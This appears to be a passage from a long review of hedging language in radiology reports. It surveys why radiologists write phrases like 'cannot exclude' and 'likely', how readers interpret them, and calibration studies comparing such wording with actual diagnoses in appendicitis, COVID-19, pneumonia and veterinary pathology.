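Another study in the review comes closer to measuring what radiologists write. Two assessors judged 100 requests and reports for CT scans of the temporal bone, around the ear, before and after a department tried to improve them. The share of reports that gave a diagnosis or excluded an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. The before-and-after design can't rule out other causes for this large increase.

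There is fair evidence that better clinical history makes reports more accurate and more definite, but missing history is much less useful for explaining why colleagues differ. Radiologists in one department receive requests from many of the same referrers, so missing history should make all of them hedge more, unless certain radiologists get a disproportionate share of the bad requests.

### Fear of lawsuits

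One argument is that radiologists hedge to protect themselves legally. If the patient has cancer, a radiologist who wrote "pneumonia" was wrong, but one who wrote "may represent pneumonia" left room for another diagnosis. In *Defensive Dictation in Radiology* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2012), a columnist admits that vague wording may protect radiologists by making it harder to hold them to a specific diagnosis, though it is less helpful to the referring clinician.

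For *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, Watkin-Bennett and White (2026) interviewed six British sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans and report on them. All six said fear of litigation influenced their practice, and many felt pushed toward ambiguous language. "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive," one said. This is direct evidence of motive, but the participants were volunteers recruited through social media for a study of litigation, and none was a radiologist.

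People may also name lawyers when they are worried about something else. The full title of *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice* includes a remark that fear of lawyers is easier to talk about than fear of looking bad. The study covers unnecessary tests and referrals, not wording, but a radiologist could just as well write "cannot exclude" to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues. Callen and colleagues note that researchers had not studied how risk aversion affects individual radiologists' reports.

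Critics of hedging reply that it harms patients and doesn't work as a defense against lawsuits. *Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report* (Berlin 2009, first published in 2000) describes seven malpractice suits over cancers diagnosed late. In one, a 53-year-old man had a chest X-ray for a new job. The radiologist reported a density in the right lung that was "probably an artifact" and suggested a repeat view "if indicated". Nobody repeated it, and two years later the man had lung cancer. The case settled for $1 million. Three others settled for $900,000 to $1.5 million, and the payments in the remaining three were undisclosed.

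In all seven cases the referrers said they would have acted much sooner if the report had been stronger. They had an obvious reason to say so, since the lawyers and insurers who settled the suits considered them negligent too. Berlin chose the cases from suits that patients had already filed, so they can't show how often a vague report leads to a lawsuit or prevents one.

These cases are not quite evidence against words like "possible" either, because Berlin complains that none of the reports mentioned cancer and lists "carcinoma is possible" among the phrases that would have been meaningful. Several of the radiologists had instead attached a certainty phrase to a harmless explanation, as in "compatible with" a pseudotumor (something that looks like a tumor but isn't). A radiologist could avoid these failures by naming the serious possibility, and still express plenty of doubt about it.

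Jenny Hoang, a radiologist at Duke University, argues in a journal article that some radiologists write "likely" or "may represent" even when they have no real doubt. Maglaya summarizes the article in *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*. Hoang suggests that the causes are inexperience, fear of liability and a belief that imaging is never definitive. The hedging could delay treatment and lead to unnecessary tests and wasted consultations. This is one expert's judgment, without a count of how often it happens. Hoang also recommends "consistent with" as a phrase for high confidence, so a radiologist could follow the advice and still leave a primary care doctor in doubt.

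McCoubrie says there is evidence that hedges don't protect radiologists in court, and cites Mezrich's *Hiding in the Hedges* (2019). Mezrich is a radiologist and a lawyer, and the article is an overview of malpractice law with practical advice, so it is informed opinion rather than a comparison of court results. According to Radiology Business' *A radiologist's guide to minimizing the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Mezrich describes the report as the radiologist's chance to record what they saw and thought at the time. A vague report gives the defense little to show a jury.

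Neither Berlin nor Mezrich compares hedged and unhedged reports that contain similar mistakes, and without that comparison we can't know whether hedging lowers legal risk. Their case against hedging as legal protection is therefore plausible but unproven. It also doesn't settle why radiologists hedge, because a radiologist who wrongly believes that "cannot exclude" offers legal protection will write it anyway.

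### Leaving the decision to the referrer

Mezrich does think that one kind of caution, recommending appropriate follow-up, can protect radiologists by "putting the onus back on the referring clinician", as quoted in Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology*. That is sound legal advice, and it also gives radiologists a reason to pass difficult decisions to referrers. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) makes the same point about writing that a small clot in the lung is "not entirely excluded". Every referrer knows that no scan is perfect, so the phrase adds no information, but it returns the legal responsibility to them.

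Ferris Hall, the radiologist whose definition of hedging McCoubrie uses, thought that radiologists recommend too many further tests, especially for patients whose history they hardly know. He also noticed that insecure referrers may feel legal pressure to follow these recommendations. A radiologist who worries about being sued can therefore make the referrer worry too, and the patient has another scan.

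Recommendations can also express doubt, and software that only counts certainty phrases will miss it. In Reiner's example, one report calls a liver lesion "consistent with" a benign growth of blood vessels. Another uses the same phrase but adds that ultrasound or MRI can confirm the diagnosis, which makes it sound less certain.

Many doctors suspect that radiologists hedge to shift responsibility. Brady describes a survey about the stock phrase "clinical correlation recommended", which asks the referrer to consider the scan together with the patient's symptoms. Among referrers, 28% considered it meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility, and 26% of radiologists agreed. These figures measure opinions of the phrase, not why radiologists write it. The referrer is often in a better position to decide, having examined the patient. Berlin accepts this reason less than most do,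 arguing that if a finding is unexpected, judging its significance is the radiologist's job, and that writing "if clinically indicated" hands that job to someone with less training in it.

### What a model would learn from these reports

A language model trained on radiology reports learns from all of these habits and motives at once. Suppose one radiologist writes "likely" for a 60% chance of pneumonia, another writes it for a 90% chance, and each supplies half of the examples of the word. The model will learn to write "likely" for both groups of patients. On average, 75% of those patients will have pneumonia, though neither radiologist used the word to mean 75%.

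Two radiologists who both believe that pneumonia is 75% likely may describe it differently, one writing "most likely" and the other "suggestive of". A model that imitates them will use both phrases for similar images, and a referrer may think the evidence has changed when only the wording has. The text the model learns from also does not show whether a radiologist wrote "may represent" because the image was blurred, because the request gave no history or because of a lawsuit three years earlier.

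Developers could label each report with its author so that the model could learn each radiologist's vocabulary separately. But the developers still wouldn't know what probability each radiologist meant by "likely", because the radiologist never wrote it down.

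## What does "cannot exclude" tell a reader besides a probability?

Taken literally, "cannot exclude metastasis" is true of almost any scan, because cancer that has spread can form deposits too small to show up. The same is true of early infection and hundreds of other diseases that the radiologist doesn't mention. So the referrer has to work out why the radiologist named metastasis.

Sometimes radiologists write "cannot exclude" for no particular reason. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist writing in The Health Care Blog, lists the phrase among the verbal tics of a trainee's first six months. Jha also says that when a CT scan of the neck shows no fracture, radiologists add that CT "does not exclude ligamentous injury". A referrer might learn something from that caveat, but only the first time they read it.

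Some disclaimers are useful, though. A commenter on Jha's article, apparently also a radiologist, points out that many gallstones don't show up on CT. Calling a gallbladder "normal" on CT could therefore mislead a doctor who doesn't know this.

### Four meanings, one phrase

Suppose a patient who has had bowel cancer gets a CT scan, and the radiologist writes "Tiny liver lesion, cannot exclude metastasis." The radiologist could mean any of four things. The clearer versions in the table are invented.

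| What the radiologist may mean | A clearer version | What the referrer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is low but not negligible | "Probably a cyst; about a 5% chance of metastasis" | Decide whether 5% justifies another test |
| This scan can't answer the question | "Without contrast dye, this CT can't tell a cyst from a metastasis" | Take no reassurance from the scan |
| The patient needs another test | "Recommend liver MRI within two weeks to check for metastasis" | Order the MRI |
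| The radiologist has no real doubt but fears blame for a miss | "Simple liver cyst" | Carry on as planned |

A referrer who misinterprets "cannot exclude" may order a needless MRI or skip a necessary one. Low risk and a weak scan are especially easy to confuse, because the radiologist can't exclude disease in either case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar patients have liver metastases, and the scan never raises a false alarm. A scan that detects 95% of cases misses 5 patients, so someone with a clear scan has about a 0.6% chance of metastasis (5 in 905). A scan that detects only 30% misses 70, and the chance after a clear scan is about 7%, not much below the original 10%.

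Radiologists often leave the next step vague too. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* (Guenette, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) classified 336 consecutive recommendations for further imaging at a large academic hospital. Only 14% gave the type of scan, the time frame and the reason, and 59% used ambiguous wording such as "could be performed". Just 12 indicated that a different test would have been more useful than the one the patient had just had.

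### Pointing toward a disease or away from it

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has argued since the 1980s that certainty phrases also direct attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. Teigen calls this directionality. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes a simple test in which people complete a sentence with a reason. They give reasons for a rise after "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…" and reasons against one after "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…".

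By this test, "cancer cannot be excluded" seems to point toward cancer. The natural reasons to give after it are an irregular edge or a blurred image, while "cancer is unlikely, because…" calls for reassuring features. A radiologist could use either phrase for a 10% chance of cancer. This is only a guess from the grammar, and researchers would need to test the sentences on readers to confirm it.

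A phrase's direction can affect decisions even when the probability stays the same. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), participants considered whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Both phrases stood for a chance of roughly 30–35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

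A phrase's direction also affects who gets credit afterwards. In an early experiment by Teigen, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But two thirds of a different group, who were told that the price did reach $20, thought the first forecaster was more right. Similarly, a radiologist who wrote "cannot exclude cancer" may look more perceptive when cancer turns up than one who wrote "cancer unlikely", even if both meant 10%. This gives radiologists a reason to hedge besides any legal protection.

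People also use words like "possible" for very unlikely outcomes. Teigen told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Asked to complete "it is possible to win…", 80% wrote $1,000. They then gave the same answer for "it is almost impossible to win…". "Cannot exclude" may work similarly when a radiologist uses it for the most serious disease being considered.

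Teigen cites research by Marie Juanchich and colleagues which found that people tend to disregard low-probability outcomes when climate scientists call them "unlikely". A radiologist who wants a referrer to keep a small risk in mind might do better with "a small chance of cancer" than with "unlikely", because it draws attention to the possibility of cancer while still making clear that the chance is small.

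### When "possible" sounds polite

Listeners may also take a certainty phrase as tact. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon and, in a separate case, insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching probability averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

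Participants then chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful put the chance of deafness at 74% on average, while those who thought the doctor was unsure put it at 55%. The 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave nearly identical estimates for the two, 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

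Tact could account for almost all of the difference between the two conditions. If only 17% of participants had heard tact in the news about deafness, and the average estimates of those who did and those who didn't had stayed the same, the overall average for deafness would have been about 58%. But participants chose their own explanations, so the experiment doesn't prove that hearing tact raised their estimates. Some might have already thought deafness was likely and decided afterwards that the doctor was being kind. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news.

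*Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes studies that found a similar pattern, in which people who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious raised their estimates of bad outcomes.

### Rare diseases and serious ones

Readers also interpret a phrase according to how common they think the disease is. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, by Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, reports two studies of this. In the first, professional weather forecasters judged medical situations, and in the second, students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. Participants took "possible" and stronger terms to mean a much higher probability when the event was common. Their interpretations of weaker terms such as "rarely" changed much less, so the meaning of "cannot exclude" may depend less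 on how common the disease is than the meaning of "possible" does.

The students' answers looked like an average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate. Averaging the two can be a mistake when reading a radiology report. Suppose a radiologist has already allowed for the rarity of a disease and writes "possible" to mean 50%. A referrer who knows that only 10% of such patients have the disease, and averages the two figures, gets 30% and counts the rarity twice. If the radiologist was describing only the image, the referrer does need to account for the base rate. The referrer can't tell from the word "possible" which of these the radiologist did.

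Serious diseases are often rare, which makes the effect of severity hard to isolate. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. As *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) recounts, people first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, presumably because they assumed these were rarer. After learning that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher numbers as severity increased, but lower ones again once a condition became life-threatening. Severity and base rate together still left strong effects of context unexplained. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) reports three studies designed to separate severity from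 base rate, which also found that severity affects how people interpret such phrases.

Patt and Schrag's experiment suggests that severity can also lower a reader's estimate. They gave 152 science students in Boston a scenario about either a hurricane hitting the city or some early snow flurries. Half played weather forecasters and chose a phrase for a 10% chance, and they tended to choose stronger phrases for the hurricane. The other half read that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries. Patt and Schrag think audiences expect forecasters to exaggerate serious dangers and correct for it. The students may also have thought that hurricanes were rarer in Boston than early flurries.

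These results may differ from the French ones because the speakers had different motives. A doctor breaking bad news has a reason to understate it, while a forecaster warning the public has a reason to overstate the danger. Readers can suspect either motive in a radiology report. A patient might take "cannot exclude metastasis" as a gentle way of saying the cancer has spread, while a referrer who often sees the phrase might dismiss it as excessive caution.

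### Does the wording change what doctors do?

McCoubrie cites a 2015 study by Harvey and colleagues as evidence that referrers are more likely to follow firm recommendations. The study compared how strongly radiologists worded their requests for more imaging with how often referrers complied. This correlation doesn't show that firm wording makes referrers act, because radiologists may write more firmly about findings that look dangerous, and referrers have good reason to act on those findings however the report is worded. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning firm or conditional wording to reports of similar findings. The migraine experiment is better evidence of cause because it varied the wording while holding the probability roughly constant, but its participants were advising an imaginary patient.

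The same problem affects research on incomplete recommendations. Guenette and colleagues cite evidence that referrers are less likely to follow a recommendation without a time frame. Their hospital introduced a voluntary tool that made radiologists enter the type of scan, the time frame and the reason. A year later, the share of complete recommendations had risen from 14% to 46%. Ambiguous wording in the reports themselves barely changed, falling from 59% to 55%. Guenette and colleagues measured only the wording, not whether more patients had the recommended scans.

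More follow-up isn't always better. McCoubrie reports that referrers don't follow 20–50% of radiologists' recommendations, and some of the tests they skipped may have been unnecessary. Weak wording can also lead to too little follow-up, as the referrers in Berlin's malpractice cases said it did. A referrer's temperament may partly determine whether they order a scan after reading "cannot exclude". Waite, Brady and colleagues note in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026) that doctors who tolerate uncertainty poorly tend to order more low-value tests.

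A further scan may not calm a patient frightened by "cannot exclude." Waite and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials of diagnostic tests for symptoms with a low risk of serious illness. The tests did very little to reassure patients or reduce their anxiety, either within three months or later. The trials compared testing with not testing, so they don't show whether hedged wording causes anxiety.

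### An ovarian cyst, reported two ways

Waite and colleagues give an example of better wording, which they credit to Stewart and colleagues. A woman past menopause has a 4 cm simple ovarian cyst, a fluid-filled sac with no solid parts. Instead of writing that "cancer cannot be excluded", the radiologist could put the cyst in category 2 of O-RADS, a standard system for classifying ovarian findings, and explain that it is almost certainly benign, with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%.

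Both statements are true of the same cyst, but the second includes a number. Among 1,000 women with such cysts, fewer than 5 would have an important cancer. A referrer who takes "cannot be excluded" to mean 10% would expect 100 to have one. The typical answer in Ridley's survey was higher than 10%, although the disease there was metastatic cancer.

The second statement also points toward the harmless explanation, so the woman and her doctor are more likely to think of reasons to leave the cyst alone. It lets the doctor weigh a risk below 0.5% against the risks of surgery and look up the management advice for the category.

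People can still interpret the same number differently depending on the context. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), Windschitl and Weber gave people numerical forecasts and asked how certain the events seemed. Patt and Schrag describe one of the experiments, in which a traveler had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if they thought the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if they thought it was Honolulu. The Calcutta group also remembered the number as higher. A risk below 0.5% might likewise seem larger to a woman whose mother had ovarian cancer.

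Her risk may also really be higher than 0.5%, because that figure is for the whole category and she may not be typical of it. A radiologist can give such a figure only if researchers have followed enough patients with similar findings. For an ill-defined shadow that fits no category, the radiologist has to estimate the chance of cancer using their own judgment.

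## How often is the disease present when the report says "likely" or "possible"?

The 0.5% figure for the ovarian cyst describes a category of similar-looking cysts. Researchers can produce the same kind of figure for a phrase by collecting the reports that contain it and counting how many of those patients turned out to have the disease. They have rarely done this for individual phrases. Most have first sorted the phrases into a few groups, and they don't all put "likely" in the same group.

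### Appendicitis in Bangkok

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) covers 983 adults who had a CT scan for suspected appendicitis at a Bangkok hospital. One of the researchers, who didn't know the outcomes, sorted the reports into three groups by the wording of the impression. The final diagnosis came from surgery and pathology or, for patients who had no operation, from hospital records. Appendicitis was present in 393 patients, a base rate of 40%.

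| Group | Typical wording | Reports | Patients with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | "normal appendix", "no evidence of appendicitis" | 479 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Indeterminate | "possible", "probable", "suspected", "less likely", "cannot be excluded" | 152 | 54 (35.5%) |
| Positive | "likely", "consistent with", or "appendicitis" with no qualifier | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

The radiologists gave a definite reading in 831 of the 983 reports, and about 97% of those readings were correct. That is impressive, but the sample excluded patients whose appendix the radiologist couldn't find on the scan, and those cases are often uncertain.

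The 95% is for the whole positive group, which mixes "likely" with flat statements that the patient has appendicitis. The paper doesn't give separate results for each phrase, so we can't tell how often "likely" alone was right. If 50 of the 352 positive reports used "likely", and all 17 of the wrong ones were among them, "likely" would have been right only 66% of the time. The 35.5% is also an average, combining "probable" with "less likely".

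The Bangkok grouping is also debatable. It counts "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate, but the Philadelphia radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues put "likely" and "probably" at the same level, about 75%. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries*, a study of trauma patients, counted both terms as certain. Under that rule, the Bangkok reports with "probable" would move to the positive group, and both percentages could change.

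### What two rereaders found in the text

Two other radiologists then reread the 152 indeterminate reports without looking at the scans. They judged whether the original radiologist had meant a chance of appendicitis below 10%, between 10% and 90%, or above 90%. If they disagreed, the report stayed indeterminate.

The rereaders moved 33 reports to negative and none to positive. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis, so the negative classification was fairly reliable, but the impressions hadn't conveyed it. In one example, the impression said that acute appendicitis "cannot be excluded" for an appendix 7 mm wide, which the rereaders classed as normal.

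Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of the indeterminacy came from imprecise language. The evidence supports that for about a fifth of the indeterminate reports (33 of 152). It is less clear that the rereaders were working out what the first radiologist meant. They could read the full description of the appendix, so they may have formed their own opinion of it. Nobody recorded their reasons. The difference hardly matters to a referrer who reads only the impression, because the reassuring details were elsewhere in the report.

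In the other 119 reports, the doubt looks real. The appendix had a median width of 8 mm, compared with 6 mm in the negative group and 12 mm in the positive group. Radiologists described fat stranding, a hazy look in the surrounding fat that suggests inflammation, in 62% of the 119 reports, 0.2% of negative reports and 91% of positive ones. They asked for clinical correlation in 33% of the 119 reports, 6% of negative reports and 1% of positive ones. In Bangkok, that request did tend to accompany difficult scans, though some referrers dismiss it as a hedge.

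### Did vague wording lead to needless surgery?

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also suggest that imprecise wording may have contributed to unnecessary operations. They point out that surgeons operated on 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports but only 3.1% of those with negative reports.

But the 61.3% is 73 of the 119 patients whose reports were still indeterminate after the rereading. Two radiologists had looked for a clearer meaning in these reports and found none, so the figure shows how often surgeons operate when the doubt is real. Only 53 of the 119 patients had appendicitis, so at least 20 of the 73 operations were on patients without it. If the surgeons operated on all 53, they spared 46 of the 66 patients without appendicitis, presumably with help from examinations and blood tests.

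Only the 33 patients whose reports moved to negative could support the suggestion, and the paper doesn't give the number who had surgery. Surgeons operated on 16 of the 512 patients in the enlarged negative group, so at most 16 of the 33 had an operation, and possibly none did. Even an exact count wouldn't show that the phrase was the reason, because a surgeon may operate for another reason, such as the patient's severe pain.

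### Replacing the words with a rule

The Bangkok researchers also tried a rule that ignored the radiologist's conclusion and used the scan's features to sort patients into negative, possible, probable and positive. The features were the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation: fat stranding, a thickened wall and a wall that looked unusually bright after contrast dye.

With a cutoff of 6 mm for a normal appendix, the rule put 46.1% of patients in the two middle categories, and with 7 mm it put 27.9% there. The radiologists' own wording had put 15.5% there. Appendicitis was also more common in both categories with the 7 mm cutoff than with the 6 mm cutoff, at 19.4% rather than 12.5% of "possible" cases and 76.2% rather than 70.0% of "probable" cases.

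Having more cases in the middle isn't necessarily worse, because it is useful to know that a patient has a 12.5% or 70% chance of disease. Resolution, the measure of informativeness from the example of the 100 reports, allows a fairer comparison. In this group, reports that perfectly separated sick from well patients would have a resolution of 0.240.

| Method | Resolution |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' original wording | 0.184 |
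| Same reports after the rereading | 0.189 |
| Feature rule, 7 mm cutoff | 0.157 |
| Feature rule, 6 mm cutoff | 0.152 |

The radiologists' wording separated patients better with three groups than the rule did with four. The comparison wasn't quite fair, however, because the radiologists had seen the whole scan, while the rule used only the features they had written down and treated anything unmentioned as absent. The exception was the width, which a researcher measured when necessary.

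### "Indeterminate" stays close to the base rate

In the Bangkok study, 40% of all patients had appendicitis, compared with 35.5% of those with indeterminate reports. On average, an indeterminate report changed the probability of appendicitis only slightly.

In a smaller grading study, four radiologists reviewed the CT scans of 96 patients who had all had their appendix removed. Appendicitis was present in 71 (80%) of the 89 patients whose appendix was visible, and in 28 (also 80%) of the 35 whose findings were initially indeterminate. "Indeterminate" was therefore associated with an 80% chance of appendicitis in this study, compared with 36% in the larger one. This gap reflects a difference in the patients more than in the word's meaning, because everyone in the smaller study had already seemed ill enough for surgery.

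The four radiologists then used a checklist of features and gave each scan a certainty score from 1 (definitely not appendicitis) to 5 (definitely appendicitis). In the indeterminate group, they gave a 4 or 5 to 21 of the 28 patients with appendicitis, and a 1 or 2 to five of the seven without it. The images therefore seem to have contained information that the original reports left out. But only seven patients didn't have appendicitis, so the second result could easily have been quite different.

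An ultrasound report that the appendix wasn't seen is little help to a referrer unless the radiologist also notes whether there were indirect signs of appendicitis. In a study listed by Stanford Health Care, the appendix couldn't be seen in 716 of 1,357 examinations. Appendicitis was present in 39.3% of these patients when the ultrasound showed indirect signs of it, and in 3.8% when it didn't. The overall rates were 32.5% for equivocal examinations and 2.6% for negative ones. Both are close to Bangkok's, but that may be a coincidence, since the test and the patients were different.

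### "Likely" and "may represent" COVID-19

A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston counted how often patients had COVID-19 when their reports used either of two phrases. In spring 2020, the hospital asked its radiologists to write "likely represent" or "may represent" when a scan suggested COVID-19 in a patient without a confirmed diagnosis. If they didn't think COVID-19 was probable, they were to leave it out of the report. In *Radiologist Reporting and Operational Management for Patients With Suspected COVID-19*, Hammer, Zhao and colleagues followed up 574 reports that raised the possibility of the disease.

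| Wording | Reports | Later diagnosed with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| "likely represent" | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| "may represent" | 271 | 174 (64%) |
| anything else | 213 | 102 (48%) |
| all | 574 | 345 (60%) |

Disease was more common when the report used the stronger phrase. As Hammer and colleagues say, both results also fit the hospital's certainty scale, a short list of phrases with stated probabilities, which puts "likely" at 75–90% and "may represent" at 25–75%. But this was an easy test to pass, because the range for "may represent" covers half of all possible probabilities. And with only 90 reports, the true figure for "likely represent" could be anywhere from about 68% to 85%, so it may fall below the scale's 75% minimum.

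A referrer who took the middle of each range would expect a difference of about 30 points between the phrases. The actual difference was 13 points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 23. "May represent" was again close to the base rate, at 64% versus 60%.

The type of scan mattered more than the choice between these two phrases. Among patients whom doctors already suspected of having COVID-19, the disease was present in 66% of those flagged on an X-ray but only 39% of those flagged on CT, even though CT is the more detailed test. Hammer and colleagues explain that the hospital used X-rays first and generally did a CT only when doctors suspected something else, an early swab was negative, or a known COVID-19 patient developed complications. The CT patients were therefore less likely to have the disease before anyone looked at their scans.

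The hospital used "consistent with" for patients whose laboratory test had already confirmed COVID-19. Counting those reports as predictions would make the phrase look almost perfectly accurate, because the radiologist already knew the test result.

The difference can be larger than 13 points when radiologists have well-defined patterns to look for. In *Diagnostic Performance of the Radiological Society of North America Consensus Statement*, radiologists sorted the CT scans of 184 patients with suspected COVID-19 into standard categories. The base rate was again 60%. Of the 88 patients in the "typical" category, 94.3% tested positive, compared with about 18% of the "atypical" and 11% of the "negative" ones. By subtraction, 19 of the 28 patients in the remaining, middle category had the disease. That is 68%, so here too the middle category added little to the base rate. The Boston reports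 left out patients whose scans didn't suggest COVID-19, so those radiologists had a narrower range of patients to tell apart.

### Grades of hedging, and single words

When a report uses a hedge from the middle of the scale, the disease is often present at close to the base rate, so finer distinctions between these hedges may not mean anything. Makhnevich, Sinvani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Comparison of Chest Radiograph Impressions for Diagnosing Pneumonia*, using 2,411 hospital visits in which the patient had a chest X-ray and a chest CT within 48 hours of arriving. About 32% of the X-ray reports used uncertain wording about pneumonia. The researchers divided these reports into four grades by the strength of the wording and compared each grade with the CT reports.

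The grades did carry information. CT results for X-ray reports with the weakest wording didn't differ significantly from those for negative reports, and results for reports with the strongest wording didn't differ significantly from those for positive reports. Results for the grades in between differed from both. A referrer could reasonably treat the strongest hedges much like a diagnosis. There is less support for treating the weakest ones as a "no", because the P value for that comparison was .030, which missed significance only because the researchers set a strict threshold of .0033 to account for their many comparisons.

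The best count for a larger set of individual words comes from veterinary pathology rather than radiology. In *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, Christopher and Ku (2018) studied 367 dogs and cats. Veterinary pathologists had examined cells from a lymph node under the microscope, and a later tissue sample showed whether the animal had cancer.

| Phrase | Times used | Diagnosis correct |
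|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 15 | 87% |
| "consistent with" | 14 | 86% |
| "compatible with" | 11 | 82% |
| "probable" | 43 | 77% |
| "suspicious" | 19 | 74% |
| "cannot rule out" | 7 | 29% |

Diagnoses described as "possible" were right slightly more often than those described as "probable". The numbers were small, so this order could be chance, and only "cannot rule out" differed significantly from the rest. The pathologists also used some of these words for harmless diagnoses, so the percentages aren't simply cancer rates. Still, these results show no sign of the order of certainty that readers give the words in surveys.

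Diagnoses without a qualifier could also mislead. Christopher and Ku counted 94 cases in which the pathologists diagnosed cancer without a qualifier, and all 94 diagnoses were right. But when the pathologists diagnosed a harmless condition without a qualifier, 61 of 179 animals (34%) had cancer.

### Scoring a phrase that covers a range

These counts show how often the disease was present, but calibration also requires a figure for what the phrase meant. Wang and colleagues, who treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities, calculate the error like this:

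1. Draw a curve for each phrase from the survey of 142 radiologists, showing how its meaning is spread between 0% and 100%. According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, the curve for "consistent with" has a high peak with most values between 90% and 100%, and the one for "may represent" is a broad bell around 50%.
2. Divide the scale from 0% to 100% into 100 equal bins, and spread each report over the bins according to its phrase's curve. A "may represent" report puts most of its weight in the middle bins and a little further out.
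3. In each bin, work out what share of the weight belongs to patients who had the disease. This is the bin's observed frequency.
4. Find the gap between the observed frequency and the probability the bin stands for. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by how much of the reports' total weight each bin holds.

The error is Σ *p*|*r* − *g*| over the bins, where *p* is a bin's share of the total weight, *r* is its observed frequency, and *g* is the average probability claimed within it.

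In an invented example with wider bins of 20 points, a radiologist writes 80 reports, each for a different patient. Forty say "may represent", and 20 of those patients have the disease (50%). The other 40 say "likely", and 28 of those patients have it (70%). In this example, the survey puts a quarter of the weight for "may represent" in the bin centered on 30%, half in the bin centered on 50%, and a quarter in the bin centered on 70%. For "likely", the same weights apply to the bins centered on 50%, 70% and 90%.

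| Center of bin | Weight from "may represent" | Weight from "likely" | Weight with disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 17 | 57% | 7 points |
| 70% | 10 | 20 | 19 | 63% | 7 points |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

For example, the 50% bin holds half of the "may represent" reports, including 10 patients with the disease, and a quarter of the "likely" reports, including 7 more, so 17 of the 30 patients in the bin have the disease. The weighted average of the gaps is 10 points.

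But this radiologist's phrases are exactly right on average. "May represent" means 50% on average and "likely" means 70%, which match how often the disease is present. The simpler calculation, with one number per phrase, would give an error of zero, so the 10-point error comes entirely from the spread of meanings around each average. If the spread represents different readers, the result makes sense, because someone who takes "may represent" to mean 30% will be surprised when half the patients are sick. However, it would be unfair to blame the radiologist for poor judgment.

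Because of the spread, the disease is also more common than claimed in the low bins and less common than claimed in the high bins. The radiologist therefore looks too cautious at the low end and too confident at the high end.

### Too confident and too cautious

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports. The radiologists were generally too cautious when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and too confident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Wang and colleagues note that this agrees with older research on how people perceive probabilities. Radiologists may well have this tendency, but the method would show some of it even for a radiologist whose phrases were right on average, and the paper doesn't separate the real tendency from the effect of the method.

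The differences between diseases are more convincing. Radiologists were mostly too cautious about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), which is common, and too confident about infection, which is harder to identify on an image. Spreading the phrases over a range pushes the two ends of the scale in opposite directions, so it can't alone explain why radiologists seem too cautious about one disease and too confident about another. For several diseases, Wang and colleagues also worked out which phrases radiologists could replace to better match how often the disease was present.

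Individual radiologists also differed. One often wrote "may", and another preferred "likely". Two had similar curves of claimed against observed frequency, but one had a worse overall score. That can happen because the score also depends on how often a radiologist uses each phrase, so someone who relies on their least accurate phrase scores worse than someone who rarely uses it.

Doubt also varied by disease in *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of readers' step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays. Readers hedged in 78.1% of the reasoning about pneumonia and 47.7% of the reasoning about pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). Their confidence was not a reliable sign that they agreed with the original report. In 23.0% of cases the reader was confident but disagreed with it, and in 22.7% the reader hedged but agreed. Because the original report could be wrong, these figures don't measure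 accuracy.

### Whose meaning of "possibly"?

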